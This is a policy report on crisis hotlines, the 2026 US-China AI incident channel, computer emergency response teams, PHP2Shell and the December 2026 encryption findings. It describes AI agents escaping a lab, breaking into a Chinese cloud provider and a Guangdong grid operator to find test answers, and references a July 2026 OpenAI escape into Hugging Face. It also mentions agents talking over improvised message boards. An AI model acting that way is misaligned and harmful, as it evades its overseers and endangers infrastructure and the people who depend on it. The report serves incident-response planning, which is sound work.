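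Lines that avoid those procedures provide evidence for this view. Chinese and Indian commanders along their disputed border can call one another immediately through at least six hotlines at brigade and battalion level, and do so during minor clashes. The US military can warn its Chinese counterparts of imminent satellite collisions without going through the foreign ministry. In both cases, the people who receive the message know the subject and have a practical reason to pay attention to it.

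Poor design cannot explain the outright refusals, however. Jiang did not need anyone's permission to speak to Clinton in 1999, and Wei's ministry gave a political reason for refusing in 2023. The 2020 call shows that the defence link can work when Beijing wants to talk. Slow procedures matter most when China is willing to answer but cannot do so in time. Either explanation could account for the 12-hour delay in 2001, because leaders using delay as pressure would have looked the same from outside as officials waiting for instructions.

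### What the lines in use had in common

The most used lines carried routine messages. The risk reduction centres exchanged thousands of notices a year, so their staff knew the equipment, the formats and the people at the other end before an urgent message arrived. But officials kept the presidential links for crises, and using one was itself a political signal, which a leader could choose not to send. Ruhl wants an AI line and an agreement on AI incidents modelled on the one from 1971, but he warns that both sides would actually have to use them.

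Limiting these arrangements to narrow subjects also helped. Navies discussed collisions, and the centres mostly passed on treaty data, so officials did not have to settle the dispute behind an incident under either arrangement. But a specialised line can still fail, as when calls on China's naval line with the Philippines went unanswered.

China takes part in routine notification when it has agreed to the terms. Its border agreements with Russia and three Central Asian states, signed in 1996 and 1997, provide for exchanges of military data, and China and Russia notify each other of ballistic missile launches. Gottemoeller and Zhukov want these exchanges to be a starting point for notices among all five recognised nuclear powers. They expect Beijing to need persuading, because its government is not used to sending routine messages without constant supervision by leaders. Agreed formats could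 help, since leaders would approve each type of message once and officials would only fill it in.

Written messages may suit the Chinese system better than calls. An officer who cannot speak to an American general without permission can still receive a text, translate it and pass it up the chain of command. Freeman and McFarland support Ruhl's proposal for a text line between Washington and Beijing that could confirm receipt without a formal reply. With such a line, Wei might still not have answered in 2023, but the Pentagon could have delivered its explanation. A receipt would not show whether the message had gone beyond the duty desk, where Norway's warning failed, so an exercise would also have to test whether messages get from the desk to commanders.

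## The United States-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By early December neither government appeared to have published who would staff it, what counts as an incident or how quickly the other side should answer.

### Proposals before 2026

The first proposals were about military machines. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that the US Congress created, suggested an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement modeled on the 1972 rules for warships. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later developed the idea in a study paid for by a fund that Ruhl manages. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, also cited the 1972 agreement as a model for managing rivalry between the two countries.

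Part of that model would transfer easily, since a navy could program a drone ship to keep its distance and give the agreed signals. The yearly review of incidents would be harder to copy, because the cause of a drone's dangerous turn may be in software that its navy will not show to a rival.

Ruhl's June 2024 plan covered civilian frontier models as well as weapons. Under it, Washington and Beijing could open a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. They could also tell each other about major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, much as the 1971 agreement required notice of some missile launches. The plan avoided the dispute over US chip export controls, and Ruhl thought it politically feasible because experts in both countries had supported similar measures. Notices of training runs would probably have been the hardest part to agree on. Unlike missile launches,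 which radar can detect, training runs are commercial secrets, and a notice would show a rival how far a company had got.

Ruhl gave two examples of when the line might be needed. In one, an American drone swarm malfunctions in the South China Sea and the US military wants to tell China that nobody ordered the swarm's actions. In the other, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is amassing money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two powers have only minutes to act.

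Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2023 to convene experts on AI risk, and the first meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. It did not lead to a communication line for AI incidents. More than two years later, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the American proposal might become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises.

### From Beijing to Washington

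In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. By July the two governments were planning talks for September, the first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators suspected Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. Given that suspicion, they could see an American proposal to exchange information about incidents as a way to study Chinese models.

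On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and might meet again in two months. He also said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

China's commerce ministry later described the New York talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The military proposals of 2021 had thus led to an arrangement that economic officials negotiated alongside tariffs. The trade negotiators meet regularly, know one another and have their leaders' backing. But they lack the expertise to recognise an escaped agent or stop it, and a trade dispute could interrupt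 the AI dialogue. Neither government has said whether the same officials will run the incident channel.

Trump seemed to rule out an agreement on 24 September, when he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). The channel is compatible with that position because a duty to warn about accidents does not limit what either country may build. On 22 September, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

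### Two versions of one agreement

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, Washington time. China published its own, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day. The passages on AI differ in only a few words, so the two sides had probably negotiated the text.

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
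| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text does not use the term, and Chinese officials still say "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the two versions should mean the same thing. But the term ordinarily suggests a system more capable than people, and an American duty officer who read it that way might not report a serious incident involving a weaker model.

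Both governments also set limits on how far the arrangement could go. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed the dialogue but called the United Nations the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

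### The November meetings

Bessent gave the fullest description of the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to EconoTimes's summary, he said the two countries were setting up a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which China's public summary of the agreement does not list.

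This description is narrower than the one he gave in September. The September proposal covered any AI incident that could threaten national security, while the November one has each government reporting on its own models. Ruhl's example of a dangerous system from a third country would fit only the September version. Chinese models that anyone can download raise a similar difficulty. If criminals elsewhere modify one and use it to attack American hospitals, Beijing could reasonably say it is no longer a Chinese model. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said on 20 November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, so this may be among the first disputes the channel has to deal with.

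Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua's account does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

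It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two sides may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met privately. China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither government appears to have made a comparable announcement about AI.

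Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They have tariff cuts to complete there and must decide what happens to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Neither side appears to have published plans for AI at that meeting. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan notes, so any progress on the channel is more likely to come from the two leaders' talks than from the summit as a whole.

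### Human control of military AI

After Shenzhen, Bessent reported a separate agreement on military uses of AI. It extends a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Lima agreement followed months of Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

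The new agreement also covers conventional weapons, but Bessent described it in two ways. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles would break the first rule but might not break the second. Being "involved" could mean approving every target, or giving a single order before a drone swarm takes off. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

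The detailed public evidence for it also comes only from the American side. The Chinese account of Shenzhen contains only Xi's general remark about human control, which is consistent with Bessent's version but does not mention weapons. Compliance would be hard to check, because wreckage does not show whether a person approved a strike.

It is not clear which line the two governments would use if a military AI system malfunctioned. China's September statement says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", and lists this separately from the AI channel. Ruhl wanted one arrangement for civilian and military systems. With separate channels, the Pentagon might send an explanation about a stray drone through the military link while Chinese officials looked for it on the AI channel.

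### What is still missing

Officials have said enough to show the channel's purpose but not enough for anyone to operate it.

| Question | Officials' public statements | Still unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Who staffs it? | Either government can alert the other directly | The offices, their hours and their working language |
| What counts as an incident? | A "serious" one involving the sender's models | Any definition, list or examples |
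| How fast must a warning and a reply be? | Notification should be swift | A deadline for either |
| Are companies included? | Nothing | Whether they can send, receive or see warnings |
| What happens after an alert? | Nothing | Any duty to reply, help or provide evidence |

Some of these details may exist in private. Governments have good reason not to publish telephone numbers or the exact events they would report, since an attacker could use either. But companies need to know whether the rules apply to them, and other governments that might be affected by the same incident would want to know what the United States and China intended to tell each other.

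### Arguments about the channel

Supporters and sceptics disagree about how much trust the channel needs. Sun argues that the two sides can begin without strategic trust as long as they recognise shared vulnerabilities. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that substance would come only after trust. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation might start with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, although distrust could hinder even that.

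The Cold War hotline supports Sun's view that rivals can agree to such a line. Trust matters more when a warning arrives and somebody has to decide whether to shut down a data centre because of it. Chan's approach would help with that decision if the first messages contained facts the recipient could check for itself, such as the address of a compromised server.

Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, considers the channel an easily achievable way to build confidence but doubts that the two countries will use it effectively. China's record of unanswered calls supports his doubt. But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable. Unlike the Cold War risk reduction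 centres, the AI channel has no treaties that generate routine messages. The exchange on testing methods could also help, by giving the channel's staff ordinary reasons to write to each other before an emergency.

Harjani also expects companies in both countries to keep pressing for an advantage whatever their governments agree. A government could partly address this through its own rules. American officials could warn Beijing using what companies disclose in response to the White House task force's demand. But a warning from Beijing would still have to reach the right engineers at an American company, and the published agreement does not provide for that.

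Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that Washington and Beijing have not agreed which incidents deserve a warning or what each should do on receiving one, so one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. The 1963 hotline operated for eight years without a list of reportable events, but it was for leaders, who could decide for themselves when to write. An incident channel depends on duty officers, who are unlikely to send a message that embarrasses their government unless a rule requires it.

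### An escaped agent in Guangdong

A hypothetical case shows the harm these gaps could cause. Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model on a Friday night, and hundreds of its agents get out through a flaw in an internal server, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. They break into a Chinese cloud provider, find stored passwords and use them to enter the network of an electricity company in Guangdong. They are looking for the answers to their test and are not trying to disrupt the power supply.

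By Saturday morning the electricity company's security staff can see a fast, automated intrusion coming from American servers and moving towards the systems that control the grid. Chinese officials may suspect the US military. They would like to ask Washington, but Bessent's description of the channel covers only warnings about the sender's own models, and they do not know that an AI model is involved. The 1971 agreement let either side ask about an unexplained incident. A similar clause here would have little downside and would let the victim start the conversation.

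In the United States, the company sees unusual traffic but does not know where it leads. OpenAI's search took four days even with Hugging Face's public notice, and a Chinese electricity company might not publish one. If Chinese officials could send the intruder's addresses and traces through the channel, and American officials could pass them to every frontier developer the same day, the search might take hours. Without a role for companies in the channel, the evidence in China and the evidence in the United States would remain separate.

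Once the company has reported the escape, a US official has to decide whether it is serious enough to pass on. The agents have read some files but have not caused a blackout in Guangdong. The event threatens China's national security more than America's, and the published descriptions do not specify whose security counts. A cautious official might wait for proof of damage, and by then the agents could have cut the power.

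If Washington warns Beijing on a Sunday about an intrusion by AI agents, and the Chinese contact is an office of trade officials, they may not read the warning until Monday. They then have to find the cybersecurity and military officials who are already treating the intrusion as an attack. With no deadline for a reply, Washington cannot tell whether Beijing is checking the warning, ignoring it or preparing to retaliate. Even a prompt reply might not stop the agents. The American company knows which passwords the agents hold, and the Chinese cloud provider controls the machines they are running on, but no published procedure puts the two firms' engineers in touch.

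Real cases give a rough idea of the total delay. If OpenAI's four-day delay were followed by the 35.5 hours that its email waited in an Australian inbox and the 48 hours that China reportedly has to answer a request on the defence telephone link, the first reply would arrive about seven and a half days after the victim noticed the intrusion. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were active there for three days.

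## Computer emergency response teams

Computer emergency response teams warn one another about attacks and software flaws every day, usually without needing a minister's approval. They already share warnings about some AI incidents, because an AI agent that escapes human control is likely to appear first as a computer intrusion.

### From the Morris worm to FIRST

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the internet. It copied itself far more often than he had intended and brought many machines to a halt. Video History Project's *Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT)* (2011) repeats the usual estimate that it affected 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then online. A friend of Morris's soon posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the worm had overloaded so many machines that they took more than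 a day to spread.

The response was "isolated and uncoordinated", according to the history published by FIRST, the forum that now links response teams. Administrators repeated one another's work and put out conflicting fixes. After a post-mortem meeting, the US military research agency DARPA formed the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to be a focal point for internet users' security concerns, according to APRICOT's *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center*. The team was based at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

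Other institutions soon set up their own teams, but differences in language, time zone and working standards made it hard for the teams to cooperate. In October 1989 another worm spread through a NASA network and exposed the problem again. The teams founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, in 1990. It now has more than 700 members in over 100 countries, including government offices, companies and universities.

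New teams have to earn the trust of existing ones. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke 2020), a history of the teams up to 2005, describes a tight-knit group that was struggling to keep up with attacks but could not easily trust newcomers. FIRST deals with this by asking existing members to vouch for each applicant.

### How the teams share warnings

Response teams contact each other directly. If a bank's team in Brazil sees an attack coming from a server in Poland, it can write to Poland's national team, which can ask the hosting company to act. A slow reply is annoying, but it doesn't have the political meaning of an unanswered call on a presidential hotline.

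Many messages carry a Traffic Light Protocol label, which shows how far recipients may share the information. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* set out four colours. The current version, from August 2022, also has a stricter form of amber.

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
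| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force, but a team that ignores them risks receiving less information in the future. The labels also set only an upper limit on sharing, so they would not have helped in Canberra, where the Medicare warning reached too few people.

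The teams also help with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the custom of telling those who can fix a software flaw before telling the public. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the supplier, and the two agree on a publication date. The supplier writes a fix, and may give it early to large users under an embargo. Then everyone gets the fix and the details together. Deadlines stop suppliers from postponing publication indefinitely. The CERT at Carnegie Mellon normally publishes the details after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists.

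### WannaCry

The WannaCry ransomware locked computers' files and demanded payment. It began spreading on 12 May 2017 and reached at least 150 countries, according to GFCE's *Developing the building blocks for a global Incident Response Capability*. It used a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had known about for years and kept for its own hacking, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool in April. Microsoft had released a fix in March, 59 days before the attack.

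In March and April 2017, before the WannaCry attack, the digital arm of England's National Health Service sent hospitals alerts telling them to install the software fix that protected against it, but nobody checked whether they did. The attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

National teams exchanged technical details during the WannaCry attack, and those in the European Union used their joint procedures in a real incident for the first time. The biggest single contribution came from Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher outside government, who noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address and registered it to track infections. The program turned out to stop whenever that address answered, so registering it halted most of the spread within hours. An AI agent that could change its own methods would be unlikely to have such a simple off switch.

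### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 the disclosure system had to handle two flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The flaws let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. PHP's developers had known about one of them since a security audit in 2024 but had failed to agree on a fix, partly because nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. Greig (2026) writes in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the security firm Calif sent the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, a much more alarming report on 11 August.

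Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reports that Calif found the flaws through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. When several teams with AI tools can find a flaw around the same time, an attacker may find it too, which makes a long embargo riskier.

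The PHP Foundation spent ten weeks preparing a fix and sharing it with major distributors. The secrecy broke down mostly in the last two days. Rumours spread on social media, and on 20 October a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' identification numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user had not known of any restrictions. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Early on 21 October, the software company Chainguard released packages that contained the fix, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting for it.

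Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026) disputes those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. However, Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, so Lorenc was right to worry that the vulnerability was no longer secret. But the early release protected Chainguard's own customers while putting everyone else at greater risk. The PHP team had reserved the right to publish early if it saw evidence of attacks, and a shared embargo works best if one party makes that decision for all.

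Emergency response teams used the day between the PHP leak and the fix to help organisations prepare. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) describes emergency notices from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and CERT-EU, the team that serves the EU's institutions. Both teams told organisations to get ready to install the fix immediately, and CERT-EU suggested disconnecting systems that could not be fixed quickly. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, the day the fix was released.

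The expected mass break-ins did not happen. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) says that by 29 October the security firm GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks, and another firm, Dream, had found 24 compromised firewalls. Dream attributed the firewall attacks to a Chinese group that used American and Chinese AI tools and concentrated on two servers linked to the US government. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a separate break-in that exposed password data at a European government body and showed signs of AI agent use.

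Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concludes that disclosure worked but that the world was lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the whole response was an overreaction. The low number of attacks is not enough to tell, because the closures and quick fixes may have kept it low. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never be fixed.

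### Channels between governments

Governments wanted their own cyber channels, partly because a technical team cannot explain its government's intentions. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three: an exchange of technical information between the two countries' response teams, cyber messages through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and a voice line between senior security officials in the White House and the Kremlin.

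The Obama administration reportedly used the risk reduction centres on 31 October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. Russia confirmed receipt the next day and used the same channel after the election to deny the accusation. The message was a protest to the suspected culprit, and there is no public sign that it changed Russia's conduct.

The United Nations opened a global directory of contact points in May 2024. Each state can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one, and more than 100 have joined. UN staff test the contacts every six months. Joining is voluntary, and a listed contact has no duty to answer.

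The EU's response teams have had a common network since 2016. Since 2020, a second network, EU-CyCLONe, has linked the officials who manage large cyber crises. It operates at the level between technicians and ministers. EU law requires hospitals, power companies and other important organisations to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. If the incident affects several member states, the authorities are expected to inform the other states.

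If an AI agent broke into a hospital in Lyon and another in Milan, these rules would require the hospitals to report it, though they might not know that the intruder was an AI agent. The developer, which might know, could have up to five days to report it under the EU's code of practice for AI.

### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, Chinese law has required suppliers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. It also forbids anyone to pass unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier.

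The government showed within months that it was serious. Researchers at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used free software, and privately told the American foundation that maintains the software, as is customary. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for not reporting the flaw to it promptly.

Foreign experts fear that Chinese intelligence agencies receive these reports and can use the flaws before anyone fixes them. Microsoft argued in 2022 that the rule might partly explain a rise in Chinese attacks using previously unknown flaws. The evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders cannot see what the ministry passes on. A defender of the rule could also point to WannaCry, which exploited a flaw that an American agency had kept secret. Dozens of security experts raised a similar objection to an EU plan to make suppliers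 report flaws under active attack within 24 hours, though the EU duty is narrower than China's.

This conflict is older than the Chinese rule. GPPi's *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (2015) found a significant gap between response teams and traditional security policymakers. Digital Watch's *International cooperation between CERTS* summarises a meeting at which Madeline Carr, a specialist in international relations, warned that close cooperation with intelligence agencies could make a team less effective. The same would apply to an AI contact point, because a company would have a reason to say little if it thought its report would help a spy agency attack other countries.

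International politics has also divided the network. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export restrictions, and its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Before these suspensions, Tanczer, Brass and Carr (2018) found in *CSIRTs and Global Cybersecurity* that response teams solved everyday problems across borders, while cooperation between states was slow to produce results.

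### What the teams could do about an AI agent

Response teams routinely do much of the work that an intrusion by an AI agent would require, but they would be less used to an intruder that adapts. Teams often share fingerprints of malicious files so that others can search for them. Because an agent can write new code for each victim, a list of the passwords it holds and the services it uses to communicate might be more useful.

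Most national teams can only give advice and make requests. They generally cannot order a developer to switch off a model, hand over its logs or stop a training run, or make a cloud company cut off a customer's computing power. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the nine-day shutdown took place entirely inside OpenAI, where a national team could only have offered help.

Several AI-specific schemes build on the teams' methods. Carnegie Mellon, home of the first CERT, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a playbook for voluntary sharing of information about AI security incidents, using Traffic Light Protocol labels. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, modelled on the centres through which banks and power companies exchange threat warnings. These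 schemes deal mainly with attacks that use or target AI systems, so they are less suited to loss of control.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a centre that would pass reports of flaws in AI models to every affected developer. This would be useful because a technique that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. But many recipients would get each report, and the PHP embargo showed how easily one recipient can leak confidential information.

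The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American AI companies, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. No Chinese developer belonged to it. China's national team, CNCERT, has been a member of FIRST since 2002, so the electricity company in the Guangdong example could ask CNCERT to contact American teams without waiting for the new incident channel. But if the agents had entered through an unpublished flaw, the 2021 rule would let the Chinese side describe the flaw only to the software's supplier, not to the American team looking for the agents' owner.

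## Sharing a dangerous finding: the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In 2026 two AI companies found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. A supplier can usually fix a software flaw within weeks, but replacing an encryption method takes years because it means changing browsers, servers and devices all over the world. In the meantime, anyone who learns how the attack works can try to use it. The companies and the governments they told therefore had to issue a warning without explaining the attack. No AI system had escaped or caused harm when they issued it.

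### Who knew what, and when

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They date the discoveries only to "recent months" and are withholding the exact timelines, so outsiders cannot check how prompt the report was.

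Rumours spread before any official warning. On 28 November The Guardian described talk of major cryptographic findings at AI companies (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). Two days later Anthropic published an unrelated attack on some of the post-quantum standards, the replacement methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The attack is only theoretical, and the security specialist Steven Bellovin comments in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026) that using it would take a quantum computer larger than the universe.

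The warning about encryption already in use came on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. The NSA and two other agencies said the same day that the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the faster switch.

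Britain confirmed the finding a day later. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had heard of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

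| Who | When | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Before 2 December, date withheld | The weaknesses, directly from both companies |
| Britain's cybersecurity agency | By 3 December | That the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use. How much more is not public |
| Cloudflare, an internet services company | By 3 December | Details it could not fully pass on |
| Public | 2 December | That AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption, and what to use instead |
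| Public | 5 December | Which two companies, and that the new standards do not share the weaknesses |

No government or company appears to have said whether anyone briefed China or the European Union in advance, though private briefings may have taken place. It is unclear whether the US-China channel would have applied, because American officials have described it as a line for serious incidents, and a laboratory discovery may not be one. China and the EU could read the public warning, but Britain also spoke privately with the people who wrote it.

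### What a warning can reveal

A warning can contain five kinds of information, and different recipients need different parts of it.

| Information | Public by 5 December | Who needs it to act |
|---|---|---|
| Event: something has happened | Yes | Everyone, as a reason to act |
| Target: what it threatens | "Some" encryption in use, not named | Operators choosing what to replace first |
| Defence: what to do | Yes, including temporary measures | Every operator |
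| Method: how the attack works | No | Specialists who check the replacements |
| Capability: what made it possible | Only that it took unreleased models | Governments judging how soon others could repeat it |

A hospital's technicians can replace an encryption method without understanding the attack on it. They need to know how to protect their systems and, unless they can change everything at once, which encryption methods are vulnerable. The details of the attack are the most dangerous part to share, and few people need them. But somebody outside the two companies should see them, because a similar attack might also work against the replacements.

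Rivals would probably be most interested in the capability. A Chinese developer could tell from the models' running time and cost how close its own models were to the same result. A defender needs only a rough estimate of how long others will take to catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI came close to giving one when they noted that American laboratories are "not the only research labs".

The target was hard to keep secret because advice on defence gave clues to it. The NSA told operators to look for several cryptographic methods, including elliptic curves other than two large ones. Elliptic-curve cryptography lets computers agree on a secret key over an open network, and browsers and messaging apps widely use a 256-bit version. The list did not include RSA, an older method. On the day of the advisory, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded from this list that 256-bit curves were "likely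 broken or significantly weaker than we thought" (Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*).

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the larger curves and RSA with long keys, so the list might have looked the same without a new attack. But there is other evidence for Valsorda's view. The NSA also dropped its previous objection to a widely available combination of old and new methods, which suggests that it cared more about speed than about its usual preferences.

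If Valsorda is right, attackers can draw the same conclusion and concentrate their models on those curves. The NSA could have hidden the target better by telling everyone to replace everything, but then operators would not have known where to start. China would also be particularly interested, because its national standard SM2 is an elliptic-curve method that normally uses 256-bit keys.

An escaped AI agent would require a different balance. The electricity company in the Guangdong example could not defend itself with general advice. It would need to know which flaw the agents had used and which passwords they held, details that would also help other attackers. It would not need to know how the American company had trained the model, which is what the American company would most want to protect.

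### Ways to share only part of it

In the early 1960s the United States shared a defence with its main enemy. It had developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher command. A Soviet officer acting without orders could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had an interest in the Soviet Union having such locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's top lawyer, described them in a public speech. Soviet officials could learn from it what the locks did and why they were useful, without receiving the designs. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, although it is hard to say how much the speech contributed.

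That approach worked because a country with good engineers needed only a general description. The same is true of some AI safeguards. A developer could tell foreign companies that its test agents had been communicating through improvised message boards, and explain how to look for such boards, without revealing anything about its model.

Ben Bucknall and co-authors, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), assess areas of cooperation by asking whether joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that ways of verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols, may be suitable. By those tests, the December attack method would be among the most dangerous things to share with a rival, but agreeing on a procedure for sending warnings about such methods would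 be among the safest forms of cooperation. Governments could write that procedure before they had a finding to keep secret.

Some details are too sensitive to publish, but some people still need to know them. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied this problem in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). A state may have intelligence that another is breaking international rules, but fear that releasing it will expose its satellites or spies. An international body that can keep secrets can examine the intelligence and act on it without publishing it. Carnegie and Carson found that after the IAEA strengthened its protection of such material, states shared more intelligence with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. But the arrangement also gives influence to the states with the most intelligence, and other members have to accept conclusions without seeing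 the evidence.

Cryptographers now have a small body that could play part of this role. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with those affected. Anthropic gave several of its members the theoretical attack on post-quantum standards on 16 November, two weeks before publishing it. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), released the same day as the attack, explained that it needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The assessment advised everyone to continue moving to the new standards. Readers therefore had a judgement from outside Anthropic as soon as they had the news.

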